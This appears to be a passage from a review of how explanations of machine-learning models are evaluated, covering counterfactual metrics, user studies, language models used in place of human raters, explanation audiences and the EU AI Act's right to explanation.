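Across all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the overall rating (r = 0.307, p = 0.004), accounting for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The correlations for the other six metrics were all between −0.1 and 0.1. The trust score may have done better because it takes into account the class of nearby examples. In the knee example, it would be 0 for counterfactual A, which lies among grade 2 knees, and as high as possible for B.

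The pattern varied by topic. For mushrooms, people seemed to prefer fewer and smaller changes, with correlations between −0.38 and −0.64 for four metrics. For obesity levels, they seemed to prefer richer explanations, since diversity, trust score and completeness had positive correlations of 0.37 to 0.52 with several ratings. For heart disease, no correlation was significant. The four mushroom correlations are not fully independent, because all mushroom features are categorical and so proximity, like sparsity, is roughly a count of changed features.

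The direction of these correlations may be reversed. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), so a lower number was a better rating. The paper interprets the correlations as if a higher number were better, but doesn't mention reversing the scale. If it wasn't reversed, people preferred more changes for mushrooms and simpler explanations for obesity levels, and higher trust scores went with worse ratings. In either case, no metric works the same way across all three subjects.

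Liedeker and colleagues then used five types of statistical model to try to predict the ratings from each of the 127 possible combinations of the seven metrics. They measured success by $R^2$ on explanations not used to fit the model, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average rating. The average $R^2$ was −1.25 for linear regression and −0.47 for random forests, the best type, so the predictions were usually worse than guessing the average. In the case they show in detail, satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, the best random forest reached 0.33 with three metrics, and adding more lowered the score.

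These results are evidence against using the metrics as a substitute for ratings, but the metrics could still contain some information. With 25 or 30 explanations per subject, the study could reliably detect only correlations of at least 0.5. Each predictive model was trained on 20 to 24 explanations, which is too few for seven metrics unless the relationship is strong. Of the 126 correlations the study calculated within the three subjects, about six would be significant by chance.

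The ratings limit how strongly any metric could correlate with them. The explanations' overall ratings had a standard deviation of only 0.22 points around an average of 2.1, and participants didn't agree closely with each other. If half of the variance between the explanations' average ratings was noise, even a metric that captured people's real opinion perfectly would reach a correlation of only $\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$. The generation method narrows the range further because it already aims for proximity and plausibility, so participants saw few counterfactuals that were bad in these respects.

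All the counterfactuals came from tabular data, and the participants were lay people. None of the explanations used concepts detected by a model, although mushroom features such as a fishy smell or a green cap resemble such concepts. None of the seven metrics accounts for how easily people can find a concept in a photograph or X-ray.

### Which loan advice people choose

When people have to act on an explanation, their choices may be more informative than their ratings. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine that a lender had rejected them and to choose between two ordinary counterfactuals, each with different changes that would get the loan approved. The changes involved income, credit score, type of employment, education and loan size.

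In a pilot with 20 people, every pair set proximity against a weighted version of it:

$$\sum_i w_i\, \frac{|x_i - x'_i|}{R_i}$$

The weight $w_i$ represents how hard feature $i$ is to change. Suppose one option raises income by 10% of its range and another raises the credit score by 15% of its range. Without weights, the first option is closer, with a distance of 0.10 compared with 0.15. For someone who finds income twice as hard to change, the weighted distances are 0.20 and 0.15, so the second option is closer.

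People chose the option with the better unweighted proximity score in 63.81% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Sparsity matched their choices about 69% of the time. Proximity matched their choices less often when the researchers applied their own weights, partly because people disagreed about which changes were hard. One participant, for example, would rather have moved to a government job than asked for a smaller loan.

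Choudhury and colleagues interviewed 41 people twice. In the first interview, each person chose between 25 pairs of options, and the researchers used a standard statistical model for paired choices to estimate that person's weights. In the second, each person chose between 15 new pairs in which plain proximity favoured one option and proximity with their own weights favoured the other. People's choices matched their own weighted proximity 80% of the time, which is good evidence for personal weights because the weights came from a different session. Plain proximity thus matched about 20% of choices in these pairs, compared with 64% in the pilot. Neither figure measures how well proximity predicts choices in general, since both depend on how the researchers selected the pairs.

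The interviewers also made the suggested changes larger step by step until people switched to the other option or rejected both. Most people had limits. One wouldn't consider advice that required a credit score above 780, because that would take years of on-time payments. Whether the numbers were round made no difference.

From these findings, Choudhury and colleagues built the Acceptability and Weighted Proximity (AWP) model, which predicts choices in two steps. It first discards any option with a change beyond the person's limits, then picks the remaining option with the lowest personal weighted proximity. It predicted 27 of 32 choices correctly (84.37%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 93%). The other 337 scenarios left at most one acceptable option, so they couldn't test the second step. Choudhury and colleagues acknowledge that they used the same interviews to develop and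 test the model. They report a 34% improvement on proximity, but the proximity result comes from the pilot, which had different people and different pairs.

The AWP model isn't an automatic metric in the usual sense, because it needs dozens of answers from each user. That may be unavoidable when people differ in what they can change. Its weights also suit only one purpose, acting on advice. A radiologist who wants to understand a model doesn't need to change the patient's knee, so the effort that matters is probably finding and checking the concept.

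### Close or plausible

Some developers restrict the search for the closest counterfactual to plausible inputs. In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) tested whether this restriction helps, measuring both performance and ratings. In their alien-feeding game, 100 novices chose meals and regularly saw a counterfactual meal that would have worked better. One group saw the closest such meal. The other group saw only meals from the model's training data, which the researchers counted as plausible.

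The researchers expected the plausible meals to help more, but players learned more from the closest ones. The two groups didn't differ in how useful or understandable they found the explanations. A metric that predicted these ratings perfectly would therefore not have shown the difference in performance.

Kuhl and colleagues suggest that people find a counterfactual plausible when it resembles what happened. If so, the closest meals may have felt more plausible to participants. A simpler explanation is that a close counterfactual changes fewer plants, so it is easier to see which one made the difference.

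The design makes it hard to conclude that plausibility is unhelpful in general. The full data contained every possible meal, and the researchers kept a sample of at most a third of them to make sure that the two kinds of counterfactual would differ. The "plausible" meals were the ones in the sample. They weren't more realistic in any way that a player could recognise, so the experiment mainly tested whether counterfactuals further from the original were less helpful. A radiologist, who knows which findings occur together, might well learn more from a realistic knee image than from the closest one. Closeness also didn't predict well which images the participants drew in Delaney and colleagues' study.

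### A concept metric that agreed with people

The evidence is more encouraging for a metric with a narrower purpose. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) presents an image classifier that learns its own concepts, along with a score for how consistent each concept is. A concept is consistent if it picks out the same kind of thing, such as a helmet, in every picture.

The score relies on a second vision model, which describes every point of a picture as a list of numbers. For each picture $I$, the method averages the descriptions over the region where the concept is active, which gives a summary $e_I$. It then compares the summaries for all pairs of pictures:

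$$\text{consistency} = \sum_{I \neq J} s_I\, s_J \cos(e_I, e_J)$$

The weight $s_I$ is larger for pictures in which the concept is more active. Finally, the method subtracts the consistency of a "concept" that highlights random regions. Pictures of one class resemble each other anyway, so random regions had a consistency of 0.40 within a single class and almost 0 across all classes. Without the subtraction, concepts that appear in only one class would have an unfair advantage.

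In a user study by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, 38 volunteers looked at the ten pictures that activated each concept most and rated from 1 to 5 how interpretable the concept was. For concepts from a late layer of the network, every person's ranking correlated positively with the ranking by consistency score. The correlation was above 0.4 for 33 people and above 0.7 for 20.

The agreement is very unlikely to be chance, even though the 38 results aren't independent. Participants were in ten groups that rated different concepts, and all ten groups showed a positive correlation, which would happen only about one time in 1,000 if the score were unrelated to people's ratings. But the researchers designed the study to compare FaCT's concepts with those of an older model, not to test the score. If the rankings included the older model's concepts, which people found much harder to interpret, some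 of the correlation may reflect the difference between the two models. The comparison also covers only one network and leaves out the simpler concepts from its early layers.

This metric probably did better than the counterfactual metrics because its task is simpler. People and the second vision model both judge whether a set of pictures has something in common, and the answer depends little on the person's goals or knowledge. A high score therefore suggests only that people will recognise the concept.

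### Faithfulness and heatmaps

Metrics for heatmaps have a longer history, and one large experiment compared them with people's performance instead of their ratings. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people for the forward simulation experiment in which uninformative explanations made predictions worse. After screening, they analysed data from about 240 people on each of three tasks: distinguishing huskies from wolves, with a model that relied on the background; two families of leaves; and two species of fox, with a model that was often wrong.

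They defined an explanation's usefulness as people's accuracy at predicting the model's output after seeing explanations, divided by their accuracy without any. The best heatmap method for the dogs scored 1.34, so people were 34% more accurate with it. The best method for the leaves scored 1.13, and no method helped with the foxes.

Colin and colleagues then calculated a common faithfulness metric, which removes the pixels that a heatmap marks as most important and measures how much the model's score drops. The metric didn't predict which heatmaps helped people. If anything, the methods with the best faithfulness scores were among the least useful. The comparison has only 18 points (six methods on three tasks), and six of these come from the fox task, where none of the methods helped. This is weak evidence that faithfulness harms usefulness, but reasonable evidence that the metric can't be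 used to pick out the most useful heatmaps.

Another automatic measure, the similarity between the highlighted regions of the two classes, did better. The more alike the regions looked, the less the heatmaps helped. A plausible reason is that a heatmap can show that the ears matter but not what about them matters. Named concepts such as "pointed ears" could in principle supply that detail, but the experiment didn't include any. The similarity differs mainly between tasks, so the correlation depends largely on three cases, and the researchers looked for it after seeing the results. Still, it suggests that metrics may predict usefulness better if they measure what a person has to see.

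### Language models as substitute participants

Some researchers now use a language model in place of human participants, since it can read an explanation and answer a questionnaire about it. How far to trust its answers depends on what human data the researchers compared them with.

Domnich and colleagues used language models to predict the ratings from their survey of 30 ordinary counterfactuals. They averaged the answers of the 196 people who passed their checks and sorted each average into low, medium or high. Without training on the ratings, the best models chose the right category about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. After training, the best result was 85%.

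The 85% comes from a test in which the models had already seen most of the same counterfactuals during training, with their ratings on other scales. People's ratings on the different scales were closely related, so a model could use one to infer another. When Domnich and colleagues held back entire counterfactuals, the best accuracy was 81%, which is still good but comes from only six hand-picked counterfactuals. The same model was right only half the time about trust, which here meant whether people believed the suggested changes would work. It was always right about understandability, but that scale was easy to predict, because every counterfactual averaged at least 3.9 out of 6 and "low" was never the correct answer.

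A model trained to imitate four individual participants matched three of them about 90% of the time and the fourth 66% of the time, so a model used in place of people may represent some of them much better than others.

These tests compare the language models only with ratings, so a model that passes them will reproduce whatever is wrong with the ratings. Domnich and colleagues also warn that developers could end up optimising explanations to get high scores from the language model. They used GPT-4 and versions of Llama 3. Newer models may predict ratings better, but that wouldn't solve either problem.

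*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated a published user study of counterfactual and causal explanations with seven language models in place of the human participants. The models reproduced most of the original conclusions, but the agreement varied between models and depended on settings such as how much of its earlier answers each model retained. One study is limited evidence that language models can stand in for people in such studies. The models may also have had an unfair advantage if the original paper was in their training data.

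*ConSim* uses language models to test how useful concept explanations are. The language model reads explanations of a text classifier and then predicts the classifier's output on new texts, as a person would in forward simulation. The paper doesn't present this as a replacement for human studies. It cites an experiment by Bombassei De Bona and colleagues to argue that the results should resemble human ones. That experiment compared counterfactual with causal explanations, so ConSim's rankings of concept methods still lack a direct comparison with people.

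*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same lead researcher, reproduced ConSim's main ranking but found serious problems when it examined why the language models did well. The classifier had got half of the test texts wrong, so a language model that always gave the true label would score 50%. Yet on several datasets, language models scored over 70% when they knew only the task and the names of the classes. Even if they correctly predicted the classifier's answer on every text it had got right, they must also have matched at least 40% of its mistakes, without seeing any examples of its behaviour. Presumably the same texts mislead both kinds of model.

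Adding explanations changed few of the language model's predictions. In one test, the classifier sorted short biographies by profession, as dentist, physician or surgeon. One concept method explained "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth", while another listed "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence *against* it. The language model scored 71.2% with either method's explanations. Explicitly telling it to imitate the classifier generally made its predictions worse.

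Poché and colleagues think that the language models mostly solve the original task and make little use of the explanation. Explanations helped most on a dataset with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where solving the task directly was harder. People can also ignore the explanation, as when a birdwatcher names the species from memory, but the problem is likely to be more common with language models because they have broad knowledge of almost any subject.

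ConSim tries to block the shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1", but Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another. They invented an explanation method whose only concepts are the class names themselves, so that it explains "Class 1" with the concept "surgeon". Such explanations reveal nothing about how the classifier works, but the method beat every real concept method because it showed the language model which class each label stood for. Any method whose concepts hint at the class names could gain in the same way.

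They recommend testing on more of the classifier's mistakes and always including this empty method for comparison, to check whether a high score reflects more than a leaked label. Giving people the same explanations and test texts would also help. If people and language models ranked the concept methods in the same order, developers could use the language-model test to choose which methods to include in a full user study.

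## Who the explanations are for

A user study shows how well an explanation works for people like the study's participants, but they may not be like the people who read explanations in practice. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about 50 people from roughly 30 organisations to find out who those readers are. Around 20 were data scientists whose teams did not yet use explanations, and the others described how their organisations used them.

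Most explanations went to engineers who wanted to check a model. Bhatt and colleagues list eight examples. Engineers read the explanations in five of them, and loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators read them in the other three. The list includes no case where people affected by a decision read the explanations.

Bhatt and colleagues conclude that explanations rarely serve end users, but they use that term in two ways. Their definition covers anyone who makes a decision based on a model's output, which would include the loan officers. Elsewhere they mean the people affected by the decision, such as loan applicants. The interviews show that explanations rarely reached the applicants, though they sometimes reached people who used a model at work.

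Only one of the eight examples used counterfactuals, and they were not concept counterfactuals but ordinary ones. The organisation in that example hoped to help people correct errors in their applications for Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. But the listed readers were engineers, who could use the average distance between applications and their counterfactuals to compare how robust different models were.

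Bhatt and colleagues count concept activation vectors among the methods that explain a model as a whole, and no interviewee had deployed a method of that kind. However, one company had built what amounts to a concept bottleneck model to detect drowsy drivers. It trained separate networks to recognise signs such as closed eyes and yawning, then fitted a simple model that combined their outputs, so anyone checking the result could see which signs mattered.

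The interviewees gave several reasons for keeping explanations internal. Some explanations could leak private data, and others took too long to compute. One insurer wanted to show drivers which past customers had most influenced their premium, but the calculation was slow and mostly returned outliers.

Explanations also often contradicted domain experts, and many organisations thought a good explanation should agree with expert intuition. This standard is risky because it would lead a hospital to discard the medically wrong counterfactual from the knee X-ray example, even though that counterfactual would have revealed the model's fault. Engineers did use such disagreements to find problems, so the standard does less damage inside a development team than it would if it were used to decide what doctors see.

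The interviews took place by early 2020, mostly at member organizations of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit, and practice may have changed since. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) still think that researchers' interests drive the field more than the needs of applications do, but they base this on the literature and did not survey companies again.

### Roles, knowledge and goals

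*Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (Preece, Harborne and colleagues, 2018) sorts people into four communities by role. Developers build AI systems, and theorists try to understand how neural networks work. Ethicists, who include lawyers, journalists and policy-makers, want the systems to be fair and accountable. Users operate the systems or are affected by the results. If an insurance company uses AI to price its policies, the employee who runs the tool, the company's director and the customers are all users.

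*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez et al., 2021) argues that grouping people by role mixes up what they know with what they want. Doctors and patients can both count as "consumers" of a diagnostic model, though they need different explanations because their medical knowledge differs. An auditor may want as much detail as a developer without having a developer's training. The paper therefore describes knowledge and needs separately. Knowledge can come from study, working with tools or personal experience, and it can concern machine learning, the subject matter or the social setting. The needs include seven objectives, such as improving a model, deciding how to act on its output, justifying that action and contesting a decision.

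Preece and colleagues mention an academic criminologist who builds a prediction tool for their own research, which makes them both a developer and a user. Such a tool might rate the risk of burglary from street photographs and explain a rating with "if there had been no boarded-up windows, the rating would have been low". As a developer, the criminologist wants to know whether the tool relies too much on boarded-up windows in general, and as a user, whether to believe the rating for a particular street.

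It works better to let the person's knowledge determine the vocabulary and level of detail, and their current objective determine the content. A designer who went by role might make a technical display for developers and a simple one for users, and the criminologist would get the simple one on some days for no good reason. A designer who went only by knowledge would make one display, which might answer only one of the criminologist's two questions. The objective also determines which experiment is right. The question about the tool in general needs a bias discovery test, and the question about one street needs an assisted-decision task.

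Classifying users by three kinds of knowledge, three contexts and seven objectives gives 63 combinations, which is too many to test each explanation on in practice. It probably makes sense to start with a few familiar audiences and ask what each one wants to know.

### Developers

The data scientists in Bhatt and colleagues' interviews wanted to know why a model did badly on certain inputs and how to fix it, for example by collecting more data or dropping some features. A concept counterfactual gives them part of this information. If adding stripes to an image of a misclassified zebra would correct its label, the data scientist has a plausible cause to investigate, but one image doesn't show how common the problem is.

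Concepts may be easier than heatmaps to summarize across many images, because they can be counted. A company with a smile detector found heatmaps useful for single videos but could not combine them across 100 million frames, because averaging highlighted pixels from different scenes is meaningless. With concepts, a developer could count how many of a model's errors would be corrected by adding stripes to the image.

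To test this, researchers could give developers models with planted faults and measure how often the developers find the cause and how much the repaired models improve on new data. A comparison group should get the same misclassified pictures without the counterfactuals, since experienced developers may spot the pattern from the pictures alone.

### Domain experts

A doctor who receives a model's prediction has to decide whether to act on it and may have to justify the decision to a patient or colleague. A concept counterfactual shows which findings the prediction depended on. It doesn't show whether the model detected those findings correctly, or how often the model is right about similar patients.

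Clinicians seem to want that wider information too. *Help Me Help the AI* (Kim, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) reviews a study in which clinicians asked about a diagnostic model's general abilities and limits as well as the reasons for single outputs. In another study it reviews, pathologists who had controls for refining a search for similar medical images often used them to learn how the search worked and to tell the system's errors from their own. Doctors might use changeable concepts in the same way, which would make interventions valuable even when they don't improve the model's label.

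The first question can be tested with assisted diagnosis and a label-only comparison group, as in the melanoma experiments. To test justification, researchers could give a colleague the doctor's reasons, with or without the counterfactual, and ask whether the decision was sound. If the counterfactual merely made every decision seem better, the colleague would accept more bad ones.

### Lay users and a bird app

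The best evidence about what ordinary users want comes from Kim and colleagues' interviews with 20 users of Merlin, a phone app that identifies birds from photographs and sound recordings. The participants ranged from beginners to people who worked with birds, and from those who knew nothing about AI to those who worked with it daily. In a survey, they were curious about almost every aspect of the system, but in the interviews about half said they would not make much effort to find out more. Surveys that ask only about interest may therefore overstate the demand for explanations.

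Before seeing any explanations, all the interviewees wanted practical information to help them use the app. Eight wanted it to show how confident it was. The interviewers then showed them three real identifications (one correct, one mistake that people would also make, and one mistake that they wouldn't). Each came with four invented explanations: a heatmap, similar training photographs, a list of concepts, and prototypes that matched parts of the bird to parts of other photographs.

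The paper lists 14 participants who would use such explanations to learn to identify birds themselves. Seven would use them to decide when to trust the app, four to give it better photographs or recordings, and three to send its developers better feedback. These counts are rough, because interviewees only mention what occurs to them, but learning came up twice as often as trust. Goyal and colleagues' experiment, in which people classified new birds from memory, comes closer to testing such learning than most assisted-decision tasks do.

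Participants liked the concept explanations because birders also identify birds by their parts, though most preferred prototypes, which show where each part is. The complaints depended partly on what people knew. Four participants, none of them beginners, found concepts such as "long beak" and "white body" too general and wanted birders' terms, such as "wing bars" and "rump". Four participants, including one of those who wanted birders' terms, found the format, with its numerical weights, overwhelming or unattractive. Three of these four were among the seven participants who knew least about AI, but the other one worked with AI. Two people with more technical knowledge asked whether the model recognised concepts first and the bird afterwards, or whether a separate program had produced the list. They were asking whether the explanation was faithful to the model, which the display didn't show.

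Expertise can also affect ratings. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, describe what single units of an image classifier respond to, using formulas such as "(cat or dog) and brown". They had 100 people rate explanations from 1 to 5. For a bird classifier, people rated how well the concepts matched the highlighted parts of the pictures. An approach with a fixed list of everyday concepts scored 3.83, and La Rosa and Gilpin's method scored 3.32. They suspect that the label "bird" helped the fixed list because non-experts find it hard to mark down. The label fits every picture but doesn't identify the species. When the same people rated whether the concepts were relevant to the classifier's task, the fixed list scored 2.59 and La Rosa and Gilpin's method 4.30. Non-experts can apparently notice an uninformative concept when asked whether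 it is relevant.

Kim and colleagues did not show participants any counterfactuals. One said they would never think of "what if" questions on their own, but two others already changed their recordings or removed the location to see how the AI's answer changed. One of these two also wanted to know how to change a photograph to make it easier for the AI to interpret.

A concept counterfactual can answer that question only indirectly. One of the example photographs showed a marsh wren that the app had labelled a house wren. Marsh wrens have a white eyebrow and house wrens don't, so a counterfactual might be "if the model had detected a white eyebrow, it would have output marsh wren". This could teach a beginner what to look for. The user can't change the bird, but can take another photograph in which the eyebrow is visible. Researchers can easily test whether users draw this conclusion by checking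 if their next photograph gets the right label more often after they see the counterfactual than after they see the label alone.

The interviews can't show whether any of these explanations would work, since participants only described what they intended to do with mock-ups. Most were also keen users, and 11 of the 20 opened the app several times a week.

### People affected by a decision

Martens and colleagues distinguish two similar-sounding questions that a rejected loan applicant could ask: "why did the system deny me credit" and "why am I not credit-worthy". A counterfactual answers the first. The second is about the applicant's finances, and a model that predicts well from indirect signs may not provide an answer.

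Applicants may also want to know what to do next, and a change that flips the output is often one that they can't make. Hashemi, Darejeh and Cruz (2023), in *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compare Wachter and colleagues' search for the closest counterfactual with a later method by Ustun and colleagues called actionable recourse. It looks for the easiest *action* $a$ that gets an applicant with features $x$ approved:

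$$\min_{a} \; \max_j \; |Q_j(x_j + a_j) - Q_j(x_j)| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + a) = 1, \; a \in A(x)$$

Here $f(x + a) = 1$ means approval, and $A(x)$ is the set of actions open to this person, which excludes changing their race. $Q_j$ converts feature $j$ into a percentile of the population. Raising an income from the 40th to the 55th percentile has a cost of 0.15, and raising savings from the 50th to the 60th has a cost of 0.10. The cost of doing both is still 0.15, because the formula counts only the largest change. Few applicants would agree that the extra saving adds no cost.

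In the knee example, removing the narrow joint space flips the grade, but a patient can't restore lost cartilage. Patients can't change many other concepts in images either, so a concept counterfactual may show a patient what the model relied on without showing them what to do. Even when a patient can act, the action may be pointless if it only changes the model's output, as with treating a swelling that doesn't cause the arthritis.

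Explanations should not, however, show people only the changes they can make. Martens and colleagues imagine a lender that tells a woman to raise her income, stay longer in her job and borrow less, while hiding that the model would have approved her if she were a man. She can't act on that counterfactual, but she needs it to contest the decision. A filter for actionable changes would remove it even if the lender didn't mean to hide anything. The search for changes a person can make should therefore be separate from the search for grounds to contest the decision.

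Explanations meant as advice and explanations meant to support complaints also need separate tests. For advice, researchers could follow loan applicants until they apply again and count how many made the suggested change and got the loan. For complaints, researchers could show people decisions from fair and discriminatory models and measure how well those people can tell which decisions to challenge.

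### The right to an explanation in EU law

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision about them on the output of a high-risk AI system. According to Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The trade association Leaseurope notes that high-risk systems include those that assess creditworthiness, so many rejected loan applicants should qualify.

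The right was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it is unclear whether it applies now. The EU amended the act on 8 July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) has marked the changes in the text. Pala (2026) reports in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for systems built into products from 2 August 2028. Pala does not mention Article 86, which contains the right and belongs to a different chapter, under the heading "Remedies". The right may therefore already apply, or it may not apply until the other rules do.

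Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* dates the amendment's entry into force to 27 July 2026. It also lists a grace period for a related duty requiring organisations to tell people when they use such a system on them. This delay matters for explanations too, because people who don't know AI was involved have little reason to ask about it.

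Article 86 doesn't prescribe any form of explanation. A concept counterfactual could describe a main element of the decision, such as an income below the model's threshold, but not the AI system's role in the procedure, such as whether a loan officer reviewed the output and could have overruled it. An organisation that sent only counterfactuals would probably not satisfy the article.

Other laws already require some explanation. The EU's data protection regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023) points out that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in the United States obliges banks to give reasons when they refuse credit. A counterfactual is more informative than a reason such as "income too low" because it adds how much more income would have been enough.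 A lender may prefer the vaguer version, since an exact figure reveals its threshold.

### Auditors and regulators

An auditor asks whether a model follows the rules for everyone it affects. A single counterfactual answers this only if it exposes a violation, such as a decision that changes with the person's gender. Even a thousand counterfactuals that expose no violation would not prove that the model is fair. An average such as the causal concept effect, which measures how much a concept changes the output over many inputs, comes closer to what an auditor needs. According to Bhatt and colleagues, banks' internal auditors also want to check whether small changes to the input cause unexpectedly large changes in the output, which can be a sign of an unstable model.

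Auditors must also consider who selected the explanations. A company can choose counterfactuals that are all true but together give a false impression, as in the lending example. Preece and colleagues add that an explanation highlighting plausible features may only confirm what the reader already believes, unless the reader also sees counterfactual cases. An auditor should therefore generate the counterfactuals independently, which requires access to the model.

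The experiment by Sixt and colleagues, which used two planted biases, is the nearest existing test of explanations for auditing, but its participants were not auditors. A closer test would give professional auditors several models, only some with a planted violation, and count the violations they miss and the false alarms they raise. One group could receive counterfactuals chosen by a mock company that wants to pass the audit.

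### Researchers who study language models

Most of the explanations so far concern classifiers. For language models, much recent work looks for concepts inside the network, and its readers are mainly other researchers. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a model's activations $x$ as a much longer list of numbers $z$, of which only a few are active at a time:

$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

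Training makes the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ resemble $x$ while keeping most of $z$ at zero. The function $f$ typically sets negative values to zero. Each number in $z$ is called a feature, and researchers hope it corresponds to one concept.

In *ConceptViz*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) built a tool for searching these features in Gemma 2, a small open language model from Google. At each of the model's 26 layers, an autoencoder turns 2,304 numbers into 16,384 features, for a total of about 426,000. Another language model wrote a short description of each feature, but the descriptions can be wrong. One feature described as referring to plants also responded strongly to "plant" meaning a factory.

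The tool lets researchers strengthen or weaken a feature and see how the model's text changes. When a user strengthened the plant feature, a story about a garden mentioned more plants, and when the user suppressed it, the story moved on to other topics. This resembles a concept intervention, except that an unsupervised method found the concept and nobody can be sure what it means.

Li and colleagues clearly state that their audience is experts on language models. They recruited 12 computer science students who had all taken part in language model research, three of whom had worked on explaining AI. These participants match the audience reasonably well, but the evidence consists of their ratings. They had to find the feature most relevant to "negative emotions", and their average ratings of the tool ranged from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5. The paper does not report how many found a suitable feature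 or compare the tool with an existing one. Researchers can also misjudge their own understanding, so a test with known answers would be as useful for them as for lay people.

### Intended audiences and actual participants

The table compares the people for whom researchers say or assume an explanation is meant with the people they recruited.

| Study | Intended audience | Participants | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
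| Koh and colleagues | radiologists working with a model | none; stored annotations supplied the corrections | untested |
| Dominici and colleagues | users, not specified further | none | untested |
| Sixt and colleagues | users, not specified further | 240 people with academic degrees | unclear |
| Akula and colleagues | experts and non-experts | 150 people without a background in computer vision, 60 with experience of training image classifiers | good |
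| Liu and colleagues | end-users, not specified further | 18 graduate students with machine learning experience | doubtful |
| Bogani and colleagues | people who make decisions with a model's support | 705 people who classified emails or sparrows | partial |
| Furby and colleagues | people who work together with a model | 104 Blackjack players, mostly university staff and students; 12 doctors | partial; good for the doctors |
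| Chanda and colleagues (2024) | dermatologists | 116 clinicians | good |
| Kim and colleagues | users of a bird app | 20 users of that app | good |
| Li and colleagues | experts on language models | 12 students with research experience | fairly good |
| La Rosa and Gilpin | users who examine single units of a network | 100 raters | doubtful |

Participants match the intended users most closely in medicine and in studies of a specific tool, where the users are obvious. In the experiments on concept counterfactuals, Liu and colleagues tested students of machine learning, who may read a rule about a classifier differently from other people. Akula and colleagues tested both experts and non-experts, but the groups were too small to compare reliably. None of these studies recruited people affected by a real decision or professional auditors.

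An experiment can still be useful when its participants aren't the people the explanations are meant for. If students of machine learning can't understand an explanation, patients probably can't either. Success with students is harder to generalize to patients, especially when the concepts require knowledge that patients lack.

### Whether a method paper has to name its audience

Suresh and colleagues observe that many papers on explanation methods never identify an intended user, and that the resulting explanations often make most sense to the people who build models. Naming the audience would settle practical questions such as whom to recruit and which task to give them. Bhatt and colleagues advise organisations to first identify the readers and ask what they need. Hashemi and colleagues go further and propose a procedure for matching each user to a suitable method.

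There are good reasons not to make this a rule. A counterfactual search is a general technique, and its inventor may not know who will find it useful. The organisation that handled Medicare applications intended the explanations for applicants, but engineers ended up reading them. Suresh and colleagues treat counterfactuals as one way to do tasks that several groups share, such as detecting discrimination. The rule might also just produce more papers described as "for end-users", a phrase broad enough to fit almost any group of participants.

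The best solution may be to tie the requirement to what a paper claims. A computer can check whether counterfactuals produce the requested label, so that claim needs no audience. Dominici and colleagues' claim that changes in concepts are more *interpretable* does need one, because a beginner may learn nothing from a change in "wing bars" that an experienced birder understands at once.
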